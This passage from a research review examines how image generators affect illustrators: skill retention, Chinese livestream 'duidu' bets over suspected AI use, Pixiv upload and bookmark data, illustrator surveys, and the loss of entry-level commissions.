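With *Artly*, the artist does all the drawing. They upload an illustration in progress, collect reference pictures, and choose tags such as "warm tones" to describe the style they want. A language model then comments on the anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colour. The artist can open each comment to read what works, what needs improvement and the theory behind it. They can then get step-by-step instructions for fixing a problem, with links to tutorials by a professional artist.

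The researchers tested two versions with 38 digital artists, who used their own unfinished work in sessions of about half an hour. Twenty-five of them wrote that the feedback was helpful. One explained that "most people I know don't understand art theory," so friends couldn't offer much criticism. The three who said it didn't help all described themselves as advanced or professional.

One version could also generate variations of the artist's picture, watermarked so that nobody could use them as finished work. Only 8 of the 20 people who had this feature used it, and they looked at the written comments somewhat less often. With so few people, this difference may be due to chance, but it fits the worry that a finished picture distracts from advice on how to draw one.

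*Artly* is meant to be what Krakauer calls a complementary tool, one whose lessons stay with the user. The study can't show that they do, because it relied on artists' opinions of their own progress after one session. The participants also all came from the online network of the first author, an artist with more than 250,000 followers, and may have been inclined to like his tool. The researchers call for longer studies that measure skill objectively.

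### Drawing live to settle an accusation

Chinese online communities where people commission anime-style characters also test unaided drawing, in a much less friendly setting than the laboratory. An artist accused of secretly using AI may face an "AI duidu", a bet that they can draw at the same standard on a livestream. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries.

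The bet usually starts when someone notices a suspicious detail in a picture, such as a braided chain that breaks off where it meets a string of beads. Either the accuser or the artist proposes it, and they agree on rules and a stake, commonly two to three times the artist's price for a commission. A third person holds the money. The accuser often sets a subject similar to that of the disputed picture and reveals it only when the stream begins, so the artist can't prepare a picture with AI. Viewers watch the artist's screen, and sometimes a second camera films the artist's hands and desk. Streams normally last about two hours, but some have gone on overnight.

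Recognised artists and experienced clients then vote on whether the original picture involved AI. They compare how the artist builds up a sketch, chooses colours and handles difficult details in the two pictures. In one case, 252 of 287 voters decided against the artist. The loser may have to pay or apologise, but the damage to an artist's reputation usually matters more than the money.

A duidu tests what the artist can draw now, under pressure, which is different from how they made the disputed picture. It works best at exposing people who can't draw anywhere near that well. A skilled artist who used a generator to save time can pass, and an honest one may fail through nerves. Suppose voters judge 100 accused artists, of whom 70 used a generator. If 40 of those can't match the picture live, they lose and the other 30 pass. If 6 of the 30 honest artists also fail, the voters are right about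 40 of the 46 they condemn, but 30 of the 54 they clear used AI. (These figures are invented, as nobody knows the real ones.)

Accusers won most of the bets (duidu) that reached a verdict. One interviewee thought this was because people seldom challenge artists whose work looks sound, but the votes can't confirm that because there is no independent record of who used AI. Losing a bet also doesn't show that an artist's skill has declined, since without an earlier test, viewers can't tell whether the artist ever had it.

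The practice is hard on the artists it is supposed to clear. Refusing to take part can look like guilt, although one accuser admitted that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Another learned only after losing that finishing the drawing live was not enough to win. A third went to the police over online abuse after her duidu fell through. Artists who work slowly, take long breaks or have recently changed their style are especially disadvantaged. People outside the community's inner circle may not understand the rules they are agreeing to.

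Most interviewees still thought the practice worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent. But Shen and colleagues spoke to only three accused artists and mostly heard about cases that the accuser won or that someone called off, so the harm to innocent artists may be greater than the interviews suggest. The bets show that some clients care about unaided ability for its own sake. Artists who depend on those clients have a commercial reason to stay in practice, however good their assisted pictures are.

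### A trial that would settle the matter

A proper trial could start with 300 beginners on a year-long illustration course and assign them at random to three groups. All three would get the same assignments:

1. The first group would draw everything by hand, without AI.
2. The second would make every picture with a generator, using prompts, selection and requests for changes.
3. The third would draw everything by hand but could generate references and get comments from a tool like *Artly*.

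Participants could spend any time they saved however they liked, because saving time is one argument for using generators, but they would record how much they drew.

Everyone would take an unaided drawing test at the start, after six months and after a year. Each test would have four pictures, including a foreshortened hand drawn from life and a scene drawn from a written brief. Nobody would know what they had to draw until the test began. A separate exercise would ask people to mark the faults in a set of pictures, to detect any gain in judgement that their drawing didn't show. Judges would score all the drawings in mixed order, without knowing who made each one, which group that person was in or when it was drawn.

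The main result would be a difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect on unaided ability} = (H' - H)_{\text{generator}} - (H' - H)_{\text{hand}}$$

Suppose the hand-drawing group improves by 15 points. If the generator group stays where it started, the effect is −15 points, and its members have failed to acquire a skill. If they instead score 5 points below where they started, they have lost some of the skill they had. If they improve by 10 points, choosing and judging pictures has taught them a good deal about drawing. The third group would show whether AI helps people learn when they still do the drawing themselves.

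A hundred people in each group should be enough. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 98 per group if the researchers ignore the first test. Taking it into account reduces the number, because it removes differences that existed from the start. In Chen, Gong and colleagues' control group, scores on two hand-drawn pictures had a correlation of 0.43. By a standard formula, the averages of two sets of four such pictures would have a correlation of

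$$\frac{4 \times 0.43}{1 + 3 \times 0.43} \approx 0.75$$

and about 43 people per group would then do. People's abilities will drift apart more over a year than in an afternoon, and some will drop out, so it would be wise to keep the full hundred.

After the final test, everyone should draw by hand for a month and then retake it. If any drop in the generator group's scores quickly reverses, its members were only out of practice.

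Losing drawing skill matters most for people who can already draw, so working illustrators would need a separate trial in which half used a generator for their commissions for a year and half continued to work by hand. Recruiting them would be difficult. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 88% of professional artists never used image generators in their work, and few of those would agree to be randomly assigned to start.

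## Do clients use generators alongside illustrators or instead of them?

An illustrator who keeps her drawing skill still needs clients who will pay for it. Economists call a tool a complement to workers if it raises demand for them, and a substitute if it lowers it. A generator could help every illustrator who uses it and still be a substitute for illustrators as a group, because clients decide how many pictures to buy and who makes them.

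### Twice as fast at half the price

Suppose the clients in one city buy 1,000 illustrations a month. Each takes ten hours and costs £400, so the city's illustrators work 10,000 hours a month and earn £40 an hour. A generator then lets them work twice as fast, and competition among them halves the price. They still earn £40 an hour, but their total hours now depend on how many more illustrations clients buy at £200.

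The price elasticity of demand, $e$, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies the number of pictures sold by $2^e$. Each picture takes half as long as before, so total hours change by a factor of

$$\frac{2^e}{2} = 2^{e-1}$$

| Elasticity | Pictures a month | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,071 | −29% |
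| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,142 | +41% |

Every illustrator becomes twice as productive in both rows, but the amount of work falls by 29% in the top row and rises by 41% in the bottom row. We can't tell these cases apart with an experiment that compares artists with and without a generator, because only the buyers differ.

How much more illustration clients buy when prices fall probably varies a great deal from client to client. A publisher needs one cover for each novel and won't order a second just because covers have become cheaper. But some publishers who can't afford to illustrate the inside of a novel now might do so at half the price.

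The assumption that illustrators become twice as fast is also generous, since the artists in Chen, Gong and colleagues' experiment saved only 24 minutes out of a possible 150. If illustrators became 20% faster and prices fell to match, illustrators' total hours would fall by 9% with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 10% with an elasticity of 1.5.

### Clients who make their own pictures

The example so far assumes that clients still hire someone, but they can also use generators themselves. *Slop or savour* (Lok, 2026) describes restaurants in Singapore that generate pictures of their food instead of paying for a photo shoot. Owners say they can launch a marketing campaign in days rather than weeks, and for far less money. Designers interviewed for Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) said they were making fewer social media posts because some clients now made their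 own. The clients' posts were acceptable rather than excellent, which was enough for something that disappears in a day.

Suppose clients now make for themselves a share $s$ of the pictures they would have bought at the new, lower price. Illustrators' hours are then multiplied by $(1-s)\,2^{e-1}$.

| Elasticity | Clients make none | Clients make 30% | Clients make 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −51% | −72% |
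| 1 | none | −30% | −60% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −1% | −43% |

Even when cheaper pictures greatly increase demand, illustrators lose the whole benefit once clients make about 29% of the pictures themselves. That share is also probably linked to the elasticity of demand. A café that would order far more pictures at half price is the sort of client that would try a generator that costs almost nothing. High elasticity therefore helps illustrators only if price-sensitive clients can't easily do without them.

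Many generated pictures don't belong in $s$, because people like Coulson might never have hired an illustrator. Some clients who try generators also end up paying for help with them. According to Lok, many diners dislike restaurants' generated pictures and fear that the food won't match, and demand has risen for agencies that can make the pictures more realistic. Restaurants that hire these agencies may not be paying a photographer.

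### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, looked for this kind of competition on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga-style art. Artists post pictures there publicly, and some use the attention to sell subscriptions, books or commissions. On 3 October 2022, a subscription service called NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of comics.

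Comics were harder to generate because a character has to look the same in every panel. When the researchers gave NovelAI the same prompt twice, it produced the same guitarist with different shirt buttons and a different guitar strap, which nobody would notice in two separate illustrations but which would spoil a page of comics.

This let the researchers use difference-in-differences to compare illustrators, who were exposed to the generator, with comic artists, who were mostly unaffected. Their data covered 10.5 million posts between April 2021 and March 2023, and about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works than they would have if they had kept pace with the comic artists.

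Fewer than one in 200 of these people used AI for most of their later posts, although the data can't show who used it for rough sketches. Newcomers posted nearly 90% of the AI pictures. Illustrators among the newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for the established illustrators.

The established illustrators also lost attention. Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it in a personal collection. After the launch, monthly bookmarks for each illustration fell by 28% to 32% relative to comics. An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei, 2024), suggests this may be because attention was spread across more works. It found that the number of new works on Pixiv rose by more than 50% between October 2022 and May 2023, with no matching rise in views or comments. If the same amount of attention is divided among 50% more works, each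 gets a third less on average.

Kim and colleagues then compared franchises, since most art on the site features characters from existing games, comics or cartoons. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. A score of 0.5 means one new AI picture for every two pictures that artists used to post. The video game *Genshin Impact* had one of the highest scores, while several franchises scored near zero. On the researchers' trend line, illustrations in a franchise with a score of 0.5 lost about 45% more of their bookmarks than those in a franchise with no AI pictures. Uploads also fell further in franchises with higher scores, but that link was much weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

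Artists adjusted a little. Before the launch, about a fifth of the tags used by the illustrators most exposed to AI were ones that AI users later favoured. That share then fell by two or three percentage points. Illustrators whose franchises had attracted the most AI pictures also spread their work more widely, but only by 0.06 franchises a month compared with other illustrators, or about one extra franchise every year and a half.

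### What the fall in uploads means

The most prolific 1% of illustrators on Pixiv posted about 15% less, while the less active half posted 7% more, perhaps because some used AI to help with sketches or details. Kim and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier studies of established creators found larger falls, of between 21% and 38%. Those studies include Lin's study of DeviantArt and a 2024 study of photographers whose work the editors of an image-sharing site had selected. The difference can't be the whole explanation, because output fell by less than 21% even among the top 1% on Pixiv.

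Kim and colleagues' study does not clearly show that generators affected working artists most. It classes illustrators as commercial if most of their earlier posts linked to a site where they sold something. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators, but the 14.3% is relative to commercial comic artists. The published estimates imply that those comic artists began posting about 12% more than hobbyist comic artists did. Relative to hobbyist comic artists, commercial illustrators posted only 4% less. Commercial illustrators may have missed out on a boom that commercial comic artists enjoyed, or the comic artists may have had their own reasons to post more.

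Some illustrators may have stopped posting out of anger rather than for lack of an audience. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* attributes artists' withdrawal from Lofter mainly to what the site's AI policy implied about its commitment to human creators. Popular artists who also had accounts on other platforms cut back most. Protest could explain a fall in uploads on Pixiv, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in bookmarks, which come from viewers.

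The Pixiv study measures what artists post and how many people look at it, not commissions or income. It also covers only the first six months after the launch, when keeping a character consistent was still difficult. That difficulty never fully protected artists, as Coulson's comic showed, and it protects them less now that generators can edit a picture instead of starting afresh. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comic artists in Britain were among those losing work to AI by 2026.

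### How many illustrators have lost work

That finding comes from a survey by the Association of Illustrators (AOI), which represents illustrators in Britain. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 gives the fullest figures in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Of the 549 illustrators who replied in 2026, 46% had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025.

More than half of respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Some 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others.

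The Association of Illustrators recruited respondents through an open link. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, it asked people to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates, and said the results would support campaigning and conversations with government. It also invited responses from people whom AI had not affected, but the invitation opened by listing lower fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles as effects that some illustrators were already seeing. Illustrators who had lost a job to a generator had more reason to spend ten minutes answering than those whose year had gone well.

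If illustrators who had lost work were two and a half times as likely to reply as those who had not, the true figure would be about 25% rather than 46% for 2026, and about 16% rather than 32% for 2025. The share would still have risen, as long as the bias was about the same in both years. But because the question was whether someone had ever lost work to AI, the share will tend to rise every year in which anyone loses work for the first time, even if losses aren't speeding up.

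The AOI also has an interest in the answer. Earlier in 2026, it and other creators' organisations published a report on the harm AI was doing to their members, and one contributor quoted in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* called on the government to "act now to protect creators' rights". But the AOI also warned against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, since the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years. That warning doesn't help the AOI's campaign, so it makes the rest of its findings somewhat more credible.

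Surveys elsewhere give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions:

- In Germany, 63% of the 856 illustrators in Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025) felt the effects of image generators, up from 23% in 2023. Feeling the effects is a much looser test than losing a job.
- Among British photographers, the figure for lost work was 58%, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Only about 600 of some 3,000 members of their association replied. If none of the others had lost work, the true share would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%.
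- In Japan, as the title of The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* puts it, about a tenth of the creative freelancers in one survey had lost income. Nearly 63% of respondents had no plans to use AI themselves.

Losing a commission to AI doesn't necessarily make someone poorer. The photographers who replied reported that their income rose 10% over the year, although their commissions declined. In the German survey, more than half the illustrators had raised their hourly rates or planned to, while 58% wanted more illustration work and most often blamed a shortage of commissions. Some people in both trades seem to be charging more per job while getting fewer jobs, which is not what you would expect from the example of the £200 illustration. Perhaps clients now use generators for the cheapest jobs and still hire people for the better-paid ones.

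Average incomes can also rise because struggling artists drop out of the figures. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and Britain and fell for part-timers, while more illustrators took jobs outside the field. If five full-timers earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, their median income is £30,000. If the lowest earner loses her clients and takes a job in a shop, she becomes a part-timer, and the median for the remaining four is £35,000, even though none of them earns more than before.

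### Adobe's case for redistribution

Adobe was more optimistic in June 2026, describing the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". It found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026, and that the share in which employers asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe argues that AI is taking over first drafts and finishing work, leaving people to do more of the choosing, directing and dealing with clients.

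Adobe sells AI tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the 8% figure is weak regardless of its motives. Adobe took the first set of advertisements from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, then had to switch to Revelio Labs after Indeed changed its policy. A different supplier covers different employers and may categorize jobs differently, and either difference could easily produce an 8% change. Even with identical sources, September and April are different points in the hiring year, and both are more than three years after generators reached the public. Adobe acknowledges that six months don't make a trend and that advertisements aren't hires.

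Job advertisements also miss most illustrators. Three quarters of those in the German survey were mainly self-employed, and a magazine that wants one drawing for an article doesn't advertise a job. If it generates the drawing instead, the number of advertisements doesn't change. Adobe's interviews are more informative about commissioned work. The clients who stopped ordering social media posts had replaced the designer, at least for those posts. Redistribution fairly describes what happens inside a design department, but it is a less apt term when a freelancer's share of the work has gone to the client.

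The best-known figures from freelance job sites are hard to interpret. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) examined data on job postings from the first years of generative AI. Demand for image work and for other jobs that AI could do fell faster once the tools came out. However, growth in image jobs had peaked in January 2021, before the public had generators worth using, and growth in the wider group of automatable jobs had peaked that October, a year before ChatGPT, so something else had started the decline. Plagiarism Today adds that the figures never turned upwards, as they should have at some point if AI had been good for creators overall.

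### Artists' pay and employment

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Gallup researcher Christos Makridis combined payroll data, a household survey that also covers the self-employed, and a survey of workers' AI use. He compared artistic occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022.

Makridis found no collapse in pay. In most of his estimates, earnings in the more exposed occupations changed about as much as in the others, and in some they did slightly better. The employment results were less clear. Some estimates showed slower growth in the exposed occupations and others did not, and Makridis thinks employers may cut hiring and contracts before they change pay. Working hours responded more clearly than earnings did. One of his explanations is that AI leads to more versions and more coordination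 without raising yearly income, which would mean artists earn less per hour.

Makridis, writing for Gallup, describes "an industry beginning to reorganize around a new technology". But his measure of exposure is not well suited to illustrators, because it estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could do or help with. A language model can do much of a copywriter's work but can't ink a drawing, whereas an image generator can. Illustrators could therefore count as less exposed and end up in the comparison group. If image generators were hurting them, the more exposed occupations would look better than they otherwise would. His results are good evidence against a general collapse in artistic work, but they can't rule out serious losses in one small trade.

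### Redrawing the client's picture

Illustrators who still have commissions often do different work. In the AOI survey, 62% had received AI-generated images from clients as part of a brief or a mood board (pictures that show the look a client wants). Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated picture. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the AOI's view that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out".

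This reverses the usual division of labour between a person and a generator. The client's generated picture already shows where the old woman sits on the harbour wall and which way she faces, and the illustrator's job is to draw it. The illustrator still uses her execution skill, which machines were supposed to replace, but has lost much of the conceptual work. A finished picture leaves her far fewer decisions than a rough pencil sketch would, and a client who has grown fond of it may not want her to improve on it.

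Some clients pay for such a copy because they need the repairs that Crabapple predicted, and others because they restrict AI in finished work. One art director told Adobe that her team could use AI for storyboards and mock-ups but not to generate people in final advertisements. Such rules protect some drawing work for as long as clients keep them.

The drawing may still pay less than it used to. In the AOI survey, 31% of illustrators had faced pressure to lower their fees and 27% had faced shorter deadlines. A client who has seen a generator produce a finished-looking picture in a minute may not understand why an illustrator needs three days to draw it, particularly if the composition is already settled. Adobe's interviews suggest that early stages are speeding up too. A film director described having to prepare pitches for commercials in two or three days.

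Some people hired as illustrators no longer draw at all. Ain Moses graduated in graphic design in 2025 and joined a Malaysian textbook publisher as an illustrator. She told Azmi (2026), in *Hired to draw, told to prompt*, that she "ended up becoming a prompt editor", typing instructions into a generator to produce the pictures. She was shocked that the job no longer involved the craft she had practised for most of her life. Her university lecturers had mentioned generators only to warn students not to use them for assignments. Statistics on job advertisements would count her as an illustrator who had found work, and Adobe could reasonably call her job redistributed.

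### First jobs

Beginners have traditionally learned on small, cheap jobs where an ordinary picture will do, such as spot illustrations for a textbook, and generators are most competitive on these same jobs. To use invented prices, suppose a studio can pay a junior £20 an hour for ten hours to draw a set of small pictures, or have a senior illustrator on £50 an hour spend one hour generating and correcting them. The first option costs £200 and the second about £50. Part of the £150 difference used to pay for the junior's training, but the studio may never see a return on it, because a junior who becomes good can leave for a competitor. Every studio can therefore save money by not training anyone, even if they all want experienced illustrators ten years later.

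The senior illustrator in this example can correct the generator's pictures because she trained by drawing spot illustrations for pay. Like the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described, she may have no successor with the same training.

People in the industry share the worry. D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026), from a British design and advertising organisation, draws on the views of 197 founders, creative directors, lecturers and other senior people. It examines the danger of adopting AI while neglecting the human systems that make it worth using. *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (Foley, 2026) summarises the report as finding that the industry is cutting things AI can't replace. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure hiring, and its sponsor, Shutterstock Studios, belongs to a company that sells stock pictures.

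In a June 2026 study of Malaysia that Azmi describes, the economist Calvin Cheng found that degree-holders in occupations highly exposed to AI lost their jobs at a 78% higher rate, and that the risk also rose with exposure among workers aged 25 to 34. The creative group had the highest rate, with 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers between 2022 and 2025. That figure includes repeated job losses by the same person, and the group includes marketing and public relations staff. A trade in which people move between short contracts would have a high rate even without AI, so the figure is weak evidence about illustrators in particular.

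Although there are fewer first jobs, Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative work, about three times the number of current professionals and students of creative subjects combined. Most are switching from other careers, more than half have no formal creative education, and 77% think AI will be very or extremely important to their new career. Even if only a small fraction succeed, they will compete for the same commissions as existing illustrators, which could push prices down more than the illustrators' own gains in speed would. Adobe warns that these newcomers risk "mistaking AI fluency for the craft itself". With fewer small commissions available, they would also have less chance to learn the difference through paid work.

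Surveys of working illustrators miss much of this because they don't reach graduates who never get a first commission. Kim and colleagues' estimates also leave out newcomers, since they follow artists who had already posted. Wei counted 69,326 people who posted human-made art on Pixiv for the first time between January and April 2022. In the same months of 2023, after NovelAI's launch, there were 66,463, about 4% fewer. The numbers recovered after Pixiv tightened its rules on AI that May, so at least some of the missing beginners may have only put off posting until people would see their work.
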